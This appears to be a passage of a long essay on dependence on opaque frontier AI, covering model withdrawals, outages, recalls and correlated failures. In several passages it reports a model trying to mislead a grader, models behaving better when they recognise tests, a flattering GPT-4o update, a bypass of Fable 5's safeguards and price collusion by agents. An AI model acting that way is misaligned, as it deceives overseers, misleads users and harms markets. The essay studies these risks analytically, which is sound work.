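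Banks and rating agencies estimated such risks with versions of the Gaussian copula, a formula that David Li adapted to credit in 2000. A common version gives each loan a score,

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z.

M is a shock that hits every loan, such as a fall in house prices, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve. The correlation, ρ, sets how much the shared shock matters. A loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold set to match the expected default rate.

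Suppose a large pool of loans has an expected default rate of 5%, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. If ρ is 0.1, the formula gives about a 1 in 270 chance of this. If ρ is really 0.3, the chance is about 1 in 23, and if the true expected default rate is also 10%, it is about 1 in 7. Small errors in the inputs can therefore make a risky tranche look extremely safe. Analysts had taken their inputs largely from years when house prices were rising across America.

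The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who built and used these models, and published two papers on the copula in 2014. Many of the specialists had known of its faults for years but kept using it, partly because traders at different banks quoted prices in its terms. Accountants also accepted it as a market standard, so a bank could use it to book a deal's expected profit immediately, which counted towards bonuses.

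The copula is evidence against expecting interpretability to make AI safe by itself. Trained people could follow every step of the formula, but that did not stop banks from relying on it. Specialists still did not understand everything that mattered, because they could not learn from the formula that lenders would issue worse mortgages once they could sell them on. A full account of an AI model's mechanism would likewise not reveal the model's effects on society. Better explanations of AI models would help only if someone who profits less from the model had the power to act on them.

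### Old software whose authors have gone

Banks and government offices still run decades-old programs. Anyone with the code can read it, but the programmers who knew why they wrote it that way have often retired. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers carry a theory of their program in their heads that documents cannot fully preserve. When unemployment claims surged in April 2020, New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

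Forgotten code can cause sudden losses. The American trading firm Knight Capital stopped using one function in its order software in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2012 it installed new software that reused the old function's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran the old code and sent out millions of unintended orders. Staff trying to stop the orders made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

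Companies can usually pay programmers to work out how old software works. Before 2000, programmers around the world searched old code for places that stored the year as two digits, because computers might read "00" as 1900. The research firm Gartner estimated the cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, but ordinary programmers could do the work line by line. No company could buy the same service for a frontier AI model today, because even the people who trained it do not know how to read its weights.

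### How AI compares

The table compares the cases on features that affect whether people can learn to use a technology safely.

| | Is the unknown part stable? | Are failures visible and local? | Does it change often? | Can it act strategically? | Can users withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes, apart from wear | Yes | No | No | One at a time |
| General anaesthetics | Yes | Mostly, one patient at a time | Rarely | No | Single drugs only |
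| Thalidomide | Yes | No, delayed and in many countries | No | No | Yes |
| The Comet | Yes, apart from wear | Visible, but the fleet shared the flaw | Rarely | No | Yes, at once |
| Structured credit | No, lending got worse | No, hidden and then widespread | Yes, with each new deal | The people selling it could | Not once buyers had gone |
| Old software | Yes, until someone edits it | Often visible, not always local | Rarely | No | Slowly and at great cost |
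| Frontier AI | No | Outages are visible, faults often are not | Yes, every few months | To some extent, in tests | Yes so far, but at a rising cost |

AI has least in common with anaesthetics and boilers, the two cases in which people achieved the greatest safety. It most resembles structured credit, the one case in which specialists understood the mechanism well. This makes medicine a less reassuring precedent for AI, though a resemblance in a table is only a rough guide. Some uses of AI do fit the safer pattern. A hospital is in much the same position as a doctor prescribing a drug whose mechanism is unknown if it keeps one version of a scan-reading program for years, uses it for one kind of scan and checks its results against later diagnoses.

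The most disputed entry in the table is whether AI can act strategically. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview found signs that the model had tried to mislead a grader, and several models have recognised tests and behaved better in them. These findings come from tests and audits and do not show that models pursue hidden plans in ordinary use. They do distinguish AI from the other technologies in the table, which do not behave differently because they are being tested.

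### Economies and organisms

Amodei qualifies his claim in a footnote, listing economies, snowflakes, human evolution and brain development as things that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. His essay also compares training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. If AI is like these examples, the gap in understanding is familiar, and his claim must be limited to technology.

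Some technologies are grown, and people used them long before they understood them. Bakers and brewers used yeast for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed in the 19th century that it is alive and causes fermentation, and farmers bred crops long before anyone knew about genes. The record is mostly good, but it includes failures of a kind that matter for AI. By 1970, most American maize carried one inherited trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, but the fields looked healthy until the fungus arrived and destroyed about 15% of that year's crop. Seed companies recovered within a couple of years because they still had seed without the trait.

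Economies are the closest match to AI in Amodei's list. People made them, depend on them completely and cannot switch them off. They change constantly, and their participants react to government policy. Societies manage them with tools such as deposit insurance and bank capital, which do not require anyone to explain each transaction. This supports Rajan's argument that people in finance already know how to handle what they do not understand. These tools offer limited reassurance, though, because even rich countries still have financial crises. Economies also consist of people, whose motives other people can guess from their own, whereas nobody has had long to learn what to expect from a frontier model.

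### Which features are new

People relied on technologies they could not fully explain long before AI, and several of the dangers associated with doing so are also old. Thalidomide and the maize crop both had hidden flaws that affected many users at once. The Comet airliner passed a misleading test, and hospitals could not now stop using anaesthesia.

An AI model can respond to being tested, which is new for a manufactured product. De Havilland's engineers were misled by an unintended effect of their own test procedure, but once investigators understood it, other engineers could avoid the mistake in every later test. A developer that learns how one model recognises tests may have to start again with the next version.

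AI models also change faster than earlier technologies that people used without understanding. Steam took most of a century to become safe, and anaesthesia took longer, but boilers and ether stayed much the same while people learned from the accidents. Ordinary software changes as fast as AI does, but programmers can compare the old and new code line by line. Developers of a frontier model can list every weight that changed without knowing what the changes will do. An accident record built over a year may describe a model that customers no longer use.

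Steam engines, like AI models, were general-purpose, and the same kind of engine drove pumps, mills and boats. But each boiler rusted separately, and one that burst in Halifax did not affect one in Leeds. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so they share any flaw in those weights, and the same copy may be used to review a bank's reports and write a hospital's software on the same day.

Amodei's claim is therefore wrong about ignorance alone, but it is defensible about AI's combination of features, because no earlier technology on this list was at once unreadable, quick to change, used in identical form across many industries and able to behave differently under test. Companies can remove some of these features, for example by keeping one version of a model for several years and limiting it to one kind of work. The history of earlier technologies would then be a much better guide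 to what would happen.

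## What happened when frontier models became unavailable

Airlines could ground the Comet because other aircraft could fly the same routes. Several interruptions in 2026 gave some idea of how easily people can do without a frontier model. In an outage, a technical fault stops the service until engineers repair it. In a legal withdrawal, a government orders the provider to cut users off, even if the system works. In a recall, someone finds a flaw in a system that still runs, and the provider or its customers stop using it. Outages are common, but large withdrawals and recalls have been rare.

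### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg News, reported that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's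 other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Customers complained mostly of lost opportunities. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in software and test their defences. She thought the halt would leave them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, told the government in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". None of the people quoted described essential work that had stopped.

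Some early users reportedly kept access. Cisco and the security firm Dragos told Bloomberg that they could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had limited to about 200 organisations. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the same programme but learned that it would no longer get access. It was not clear how Anthropic decided who could continue.

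On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the technique that prompted the order in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the restored product differed slightly from the original.

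Customers could have switched to Opus 4.8 or a rival's model during those weeks, but neither Anthropic's announcements nor Bloomberg Government's report includes figures on how many did or how much worse their work became. Most could probably manage, since the new models had been public for only three days and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. The withdrawal, which Brunnermeier cites as a sign of dependence, is better evidence that a model can disappear within hours. The organisations that had used Mythos longest were those with the preview, and at least two of them never lost access.

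An earlier order came closer to testing established reliance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms. Agencies that had built work around Claude would have had to change it. But they could still buy AI from other companies, so even this order tested whether they could replace a supplier, not whether they could work without frontier AI.

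### A disagreement about how dangerous the model was

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic said the directive included no details of the security concern. The company reviewed the researchers' report and found that less capable models, including some made by its rivals, could identify the same weaknesses. It objected to "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

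Anthropic's comparison is a good reply to the claim that this technique gave attackers something new, but it doesn't rule out someone finding a more dangerous one. Anthropic thinks that perfect protection is probably impossible and that someone will eventually find a way to broadly defeat its safeguards. Some critics thought the company had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. Almost all the public detail about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting its models back. The company reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

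The dispute was harder to settle because nobody could work out from the model's weights everything people might get it to do. Testers could list only what people had already got it to do, so officials and the developer could agree about what a demonstration showed and still disagree about the danger. Anthropic has since proposed a way to compare known bypasses, scoring each by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The scores would not reveal undiscovered bypasses.

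### Outages in 2026

Outages happen far more often than withdrawals. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, recorded 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services from January 2025 to October 2026. At the 17 companies that make large AI models, 709 incidents lasting between an hour and a day disrupted services used by developers. These incidents averaged about 3.6 hours. In roughly 14% of all hours, at least one of these companies had such a disruption.

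When providers gave a cause, the most common were failures at cloud suppliers (27%), changes to software or settings (20%) and too much demand (19%). Engineers can repair faults like these without understanding a model's weights, so outages are better evidence of reliance on AI than of its opacity. But providers gave no root cause in 95% of their status reports.

The effect of an outage also depends on how customers connect to the model. On 2 March, Claude's website and apps failed during what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand". But businesses that had built Claude into their own systems were unaffected, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management.

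OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) records that users of several Claude services got errors and blank replies on 23 June. Fable 5 was still switched off then, so customers who had moved to another Claude model may have had trouble with that one too. The OECD's assessment, which is AI-generated, counts the disruption to users as harm. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) uses the same framework but finds no harm from an outage in July. Such records are useful for confirming that an outage happened, but not for estimating how much harm it did.

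The most revealing outage came on 3 September, when three large services failed on the same morning. The times below are in US Eastern Time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026), which both drew on the companies' status pages.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
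|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Shortly after 9:25 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | Shortly after 9:25 a.m. | About 1 p.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 a.m. | First fix at 11:17 a.m., then more errors; restored by 1:07 p.m. | A routing error |

Ticong calculated that all three were affected for 93 minutes, which matches the time from the first ChatGPT errors to Claude's recovery. Some users probably had ChatGPT back for part of that time, because OpenAI made its first fix after 34 minutes and reported a second period of errors later.

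A second provider helped little while both were failing. Duke University's IT department, for example, had already warned of trouble with OpenAI's services when it added at 11:29 a.m. that Claude was having problems too (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). Even when another provider is working, software built for one provider cannot switch automatically unless engineers have prepared it to, as Ticong points out.

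No common cause had been confirmed when Xinhua reported on the outages the next day. The Memphis failure may have affected Claude, because Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro mentions speculation that users switching from Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed the routing error.

### Interruptions as natural experiments

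Researchers can learn more from an interruption if they compare the people it affected with similar people it did not. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group).

If 20% of programmers in one country were active before a ban and 22% afterwards, while the share elsewhere rose from 20% to 21%, the estimated effect of the ban is one percentage point. The estimate is sound only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

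Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023 over privacy concerns. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began. Experienced programmers showed no systematic change in overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% *more* likely to do visible work during the first two working days of the ban, but the effect then shrank.

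An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about half for two working days. The revised paper supersedes it, and the difference shows how sensitive such short studies can be to their methods. The ban was also easy to get around. Programmers could use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, and some people probably reached ChatGPT through VPNs that hid their location. ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time and often wrong about code, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

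Share trading reacted more clearly to early outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. They lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell by roughly 10%, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to place orders. Volume fell more for companies that had just published news. Prices also moved less, which the researchers took as a sign that fewer people were trading on new information. Markets kept working, but some investors apparently waited or traded less.

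Recent evidence comes from a small and unusual part of finance. Wu studied programs that trade on Ethereum, a public blockchain, for example by buying an asset in one place and selling it for more in another. Because the blockchain records both new programs and their trades, he could see whether an AI outage stopped people from building software or stopped existing software from working.

After an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program, as a share of the usual number, was:

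| Day of outage | One day later | Two days later | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 82% | 66% | 123% |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. The margin of error runs from almost no loss to about 31%, and the rebound on the last day could be due to chance. The same operators' releases of contracts unrelated to trading stayed near the usual rate, so a general slowdown is a less likely explanation.

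Programs already in use mostly kept trading. During outages, the number of trades that exploited price differences was 99% of normal. The programs that make these trades have to decide within milliseconds, and a request to a large AI model takes seconds, so they had little use for one while trading. One possible exception was sales of borrowers' collateral, which were well below normal during outages, but the timing did not clearly match the failures and Wu does not settle on a cause.

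These results suggest that developers relied on AI to write software but not to run it. Many developers delayed their releases when one AI company failed, even though others were often working, which suggests that they were slow to switch to another. Wu could not see which tools anyone used, so this is an inference. An outage of a few hours may also understate the effects of a long one. Trading programs need updating as markets change, so a developer who could not release new ones for six months would probably lose business even if the old ones ran perfectly.

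### Whether people keep skills they hand to AI

Outages can also show whether people still know how to work without AI. As Wu notes, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. This suggests that the staff had learned from the assistant rather than just relying on it. If the same were true elsewhere, using AI could make people better at doing the work when it fails.

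Other evidence points the opposite way. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or in workload may explain part of the fall. The AI was also a specialised image program, not a frontier model.

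A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the loss.

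The way people use AI may explain much of the difference. A support worker reads a suggested reply, decides whether to send it and sees how the customer responds, so she gets practice as well as help. A student who copies an answer gets no practice or feedback. If so, insurance claims assessors who review a model's reasoning might keep their skills, while those who only approve its decisions might not.

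These studies show that individuals can lose or gain skill within months. None of them followed a workplace for the years it could take experienced people to leave and new ones to replace them, so they don't show whether a company could still run its claims department by hand five years after giving the work to AI.

### Why a recall would be harder

When a model is unavailable, users have to find another way to work. Recalling a model is harder because it still gives useful answers, and somebody has to decide that stopping is worth the disruption.

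Suppose a developer warns a bank that its lending model may have a hidden fault. Stopping would cost the bank S euros a day, and if the fault affects its loans, continuing would cost D euros a day. Let p be the chance that the bank is affected. On average, stopping is cheaper if

p × D > S, or p > S ÷ D.

If stopping costs €50,000 and the fault would cost €1 million, the bank should stop once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is affected. If experienced staff leave and the cost of stopping rises to €300,000, the threshold rises to 30%. If the bank also expects borrowers to bear half the damage, its threshold doubles to 60%, so it might keep using a model that is more likely than not to be faulty.

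Opacity adds to the problem because it makes p hard to estimate. A carmaker that finds a weak brake part can list the cars that contain it, but a developer that finds a fault in a model's weights may not know which customers' work will trigger it, even though every copy has the fault. Each customer can therefore hope to be unaffected.

It may also take time to notice a problem. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's answers worse while the service kept running. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), they first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a related fault from December 2024, in which its software for one type of chip occasionally discarded the most probable word. Engineers could find and fix these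 faults because people had written the software. If a fault lay in the model's weights, there might be no comparable line of code to correct.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later, which is the closest thing to a recall so far. The reversal was comparatively easy because the flaw was obvious, the older version was ready, and few people could have come to depend on the new one so quickly.

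Users can also resist losing a model they are used to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o because it was launching a new product, not because it had found a new danger, so users might accept a safety recall more readily. But their reaction shows that users don't always accept a newer, more capable model as a fallback.

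A provider that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for its customers. Anthropic did this in June under a legal order, when its customers had hardly begun to rely on the new models. A provider that found a hidden fault after years of use would have to weigh the uncertain harm from the fault against the disruption that switching off the model would cause to hospitals, banks and other customers. If people had downloaded the model, the provider could publish a warning but could not switch off their copies.

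## Whether one hidden flaw could strike many users at once

Banks, hospitals and insurers that use the same AI model run copies of the same weights, so if one of them finds a flaw, the others have it too. Buyers usually judge a model by how often it fails, but that rate does not measure how many of them would fail at the same time. People notice when several services go down at once, as three did one morning in September 2026, but a hidden flaw could affect just as many users while every service seemed to be working.

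### The same average with a much worse bad year

Suppose 100 firms use AI for important work, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error in any year. On average, one firm a year has such an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly k firms have one is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms from 100. Adding up the results for ten firms or more gives a chance of about 8 in 100 million.

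Now suppose that all the firms share one model, and that the 1% is the chance of a single flaw striking all of them. Every firm then fails in one year out of 100 and none fails in the other 99, so the average is still one failure a year. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which failures occur together more often than they would by chance.

The difference matters because people plan fallbacks for ordinary trouble. Suppose outside contractors could take over the work of up to five failing firms at a time. If errors were independent, more than five firms would fail in only about one year in 1,900, and usually just one would go without help. The shared flaw would leave 95 firms without help in one year out of 100.

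Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n firms each have an error rate of p, and ρ is the average correlation between two firms' errors, the variance of the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

The correlation is 0 if one firm's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if the firms always fail together. For the 100 firms:

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures | Variance | Standard deviation |
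|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 59.8 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 9.9 |

The correlation would be about 0.6, for example, if 78 firms shared one model and one flaw while the other 22 failed independently. Dividing n by the square bracket gives the number of independent firms whose failure rate would vary as much as that of the n correlated firms. At ρ = 0.6, the 100 firms are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and so are a million firms.

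*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that different models can fail at the same time, because models trained on similar data may go wrong in the same way. A customer who switches to another developer's model may therefore still face some of the risk.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with crops such as the American maize of 1970, whose plants shared one weakness. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if a shared weakness never causes a disaster.

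In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiters or an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. One firm picks first, and the other takes the best remaining person on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's next choice, so one mistaken ranking can make both hires worse. If the second firm uses its own recruiters, it gets a separate assessment of the candidates. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can have good reason to adopt the more accurate algorithm, yet both can end up with worse hires than if neither had used it.

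This does not show that the loss is common or large. A nearly perfect algorithm would find the best two candidates, so sharing it would do no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the welfare a hiring market can lose this way, and concludes that the overall risk in the market it studies does not seem grave.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

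Buying from several developers protects customers only if the developers' models fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

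These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. They measure how similar the mistakes are, not how often two models fail together, so they are not values of ρ. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the result shows that 20 separate firms may reject many of the same people.

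More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remaining behaviour was. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, though seven models are too few to settle the matter.

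If this pattern holds, better models would fail less often, but their failures would be more likely to coincide. Suppose the error rate of the 100 firms falls from 1% to 0.5% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The average number of failures halves, but the variance stays at about 30.

The most recent evidence comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which studied 15 open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's activations whether it treats a claim as true. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But mixing families hardly reduced shared errors. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did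 slightly worse than same-family pairs.

The reason is partly arithmetic. If two models have the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

Models that are often wrong will often be wrong together by chance, whatever the correlation, but correlation matters more when errors are rare. If each model fails 1% of the time, two independent models would both fail in 1 case out of 10,000. With a correlation of 0.26 they would both fail in about 27 cases, and with 0.36 in about 37. Mixing families could therefore prevent about a quarter of rare joint failures, provided that rare errors are as correlated as common ones, which the study did not test.

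### Whether variety among AI agents protects markets

Markets can work well even if many traders are naive, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that this depends on the mistakes being independent, and that agents running the same model may make the same ones.

Agreement between agents is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. When the models had accurate information, prices moved closer to the asset's true value as more models took part. When every model received commentary calling the asset 25% to 30% overvalued, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline once language models did all the trading. This was a severe test, because the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value.

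Rajan finds the variety among models somewhat reassuring. His slides cite Anand and colleagues for the claim that differences in AI design and training weaken coordination. Investors who coordinate poorly are less likely to all withdraw their money at once. But in the mutual fund experiment, the language models that disagreed were identical copies with identical instructions.

The copies made different choices only when the fund was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak, so that the best choice depended on what the others did. Some copies predicted that the rest would stay and some predicted that they would leave, and tiny numerical differences in the computation were enough to change a copy's prediction. When the researchers gave each copy a slightly different private signal about the fund, the copies all adopted the same kind of rule. The experiment shows that users of one model will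 not always act alike, but this may be true only of problems with several defensible answers.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested mixed groups in a simulated market where AI agents set prices. Two language-model agents that both aimed for long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one of them aimed only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, the increase was between 2% and 8%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

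These results support Rajan on harms that require agents to respond to one another, such as collusion. But models can share a misreading without any coordination. If a hundred banks use models that overlook the same note in an annual report, they will all make the same mistake.

### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The investors who used portfolio insurance in 1987, the precedent Rajan cites, did not need to coordinate either. Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting losses. In a simple version, an investor chooses a floor that the portfolio should stay above and holds

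shares = m × (portfolio value − floor),

with the rest in safer assets. Suppose a fund has $100 million, a floor of $80 million and a multiplier, m, of 3. It holds $60 million in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and its shares $54 million. The formula now allows only $42 million in shares, so the fund sells $12 million.

One fund can do this without disturbing the market, but when many do it together, their selling lowers prices and the formula tells them to sell again. If each 1% fall causes enough selling to push prices down by another κ%, then

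total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ).

With κ at 0.5, an initial fall of 5% becomes 10%.

By October 1987, investors held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under such formulas, and a few institutions did much of the selling, according to research cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). On 19 October, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by almost 23%. Portfolio insurance was probably not the only cause, since markets also fell sharply in countries where few investors used it. Anyone could follow the formula step by step, and it was reasonable for a single fund, but it became dangerous because so many investors used it at once.

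### A simulation of AI-run investing

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulation to test whether AI investment advisers could cause similar selling. It uses 33 years of daily returns from 20 large American companies. In the main version, AI agents manage 5% of the market. Each agent assesses every share, checks its client's risk and trades immediately.

The agents follow rules and are not language models. Kohli set the similarity of their views using Ross and colleagues' estimate that about half the variation in a model's behaviour is common to all models. About 80% of clients use one provider, in line with current chatbot use. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of 15%. On these assumptions, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve.

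Kohli measured fragility by how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days, using a fall so large that only 1% of periods were worse. That fall was 0.6% of the market's value when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from traditional automated advisers, which worked from the same views but reviewed each client only once a month. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was about 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the slower crisis of 2008, the final fall was slightly smaller because the agents sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

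Whether it mattered that most clients used one provider depended on what went wrong:

| What goes wrong | Effect of concentration on one provider |
|---|---|
| Agents sell across the whole market | None. Ten equal providers did no better |
| One provider's models misread the news | Large. Prices fell 1.05% if it served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10% |
| Every provider's models misread the news | Almost none. Prices fell 1.2% to 1.3% either way |
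| Agents crowd into the same shares | Small |

Concentration did not increase market-wide selling, because an agent that dislikes one share usually buys another. The whole market falls when the agents' risk rules require them all to hold fewer shares. Kohli also concludes that a wider range of models would reduce crowding into individual shares, but the effect in the simulation was small. Ten equal providers reduced crowding by 1% when agents made modest bets on their views and by 5% when they made large ones, and only the 5% figure exceeded its margin of error. Advice better suited to each client reduced crowding by 10% and 15%, respectively.

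The remedies that worked changed the agents' automatic trading. Spreading trades over five days reduced the worst falls by 24%, and giving clients' risk rules different settings reduced them by 52%. Capping the agents' trading on heavy days reduced them by 27% to 59%, depending on how strict the cap was. Combining all three reduced the falls by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to the agents' views cost clients money and, at high levels, made the falls worse.

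The finding that more providers would not help depends partly on the design of Kohli's simulation, which applies the same risk rules whichever provider a client uses. If the models chose the rules themselves, clients who shared a model might also share its rules, and concentration could then increase market-wide selling. The simulation also leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell, or try to sell before them.

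In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, put more weight on the shared model. They argue mathematically that a flaw common to all agents creates a minimum level of risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk, which will fall only if fewer firms depend on the same model. Their numbers are illustrative, so they do not show how large the minimum risk would be. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Kohli also finds concentration harmful when one provider's models go wrong.

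### An update that reached every user

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a small example of one flaw affecting many users at once. OpenAI had changed how it rewarded the model in training, partly by using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to answers. The new version did well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The update soon reached everyone who used the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recognised how serious the problem was only after the release.

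Sharing a model also made the repair easier, since a hundred separately built chatbots would each have needed their own. But a less obvious flaw could have lasted much longer. If the update had made the model rate weak borrowers slightly too highly, each bank might have noticed only a few extra bad loans, many months later, and blamed the economy.

### What opacity adds

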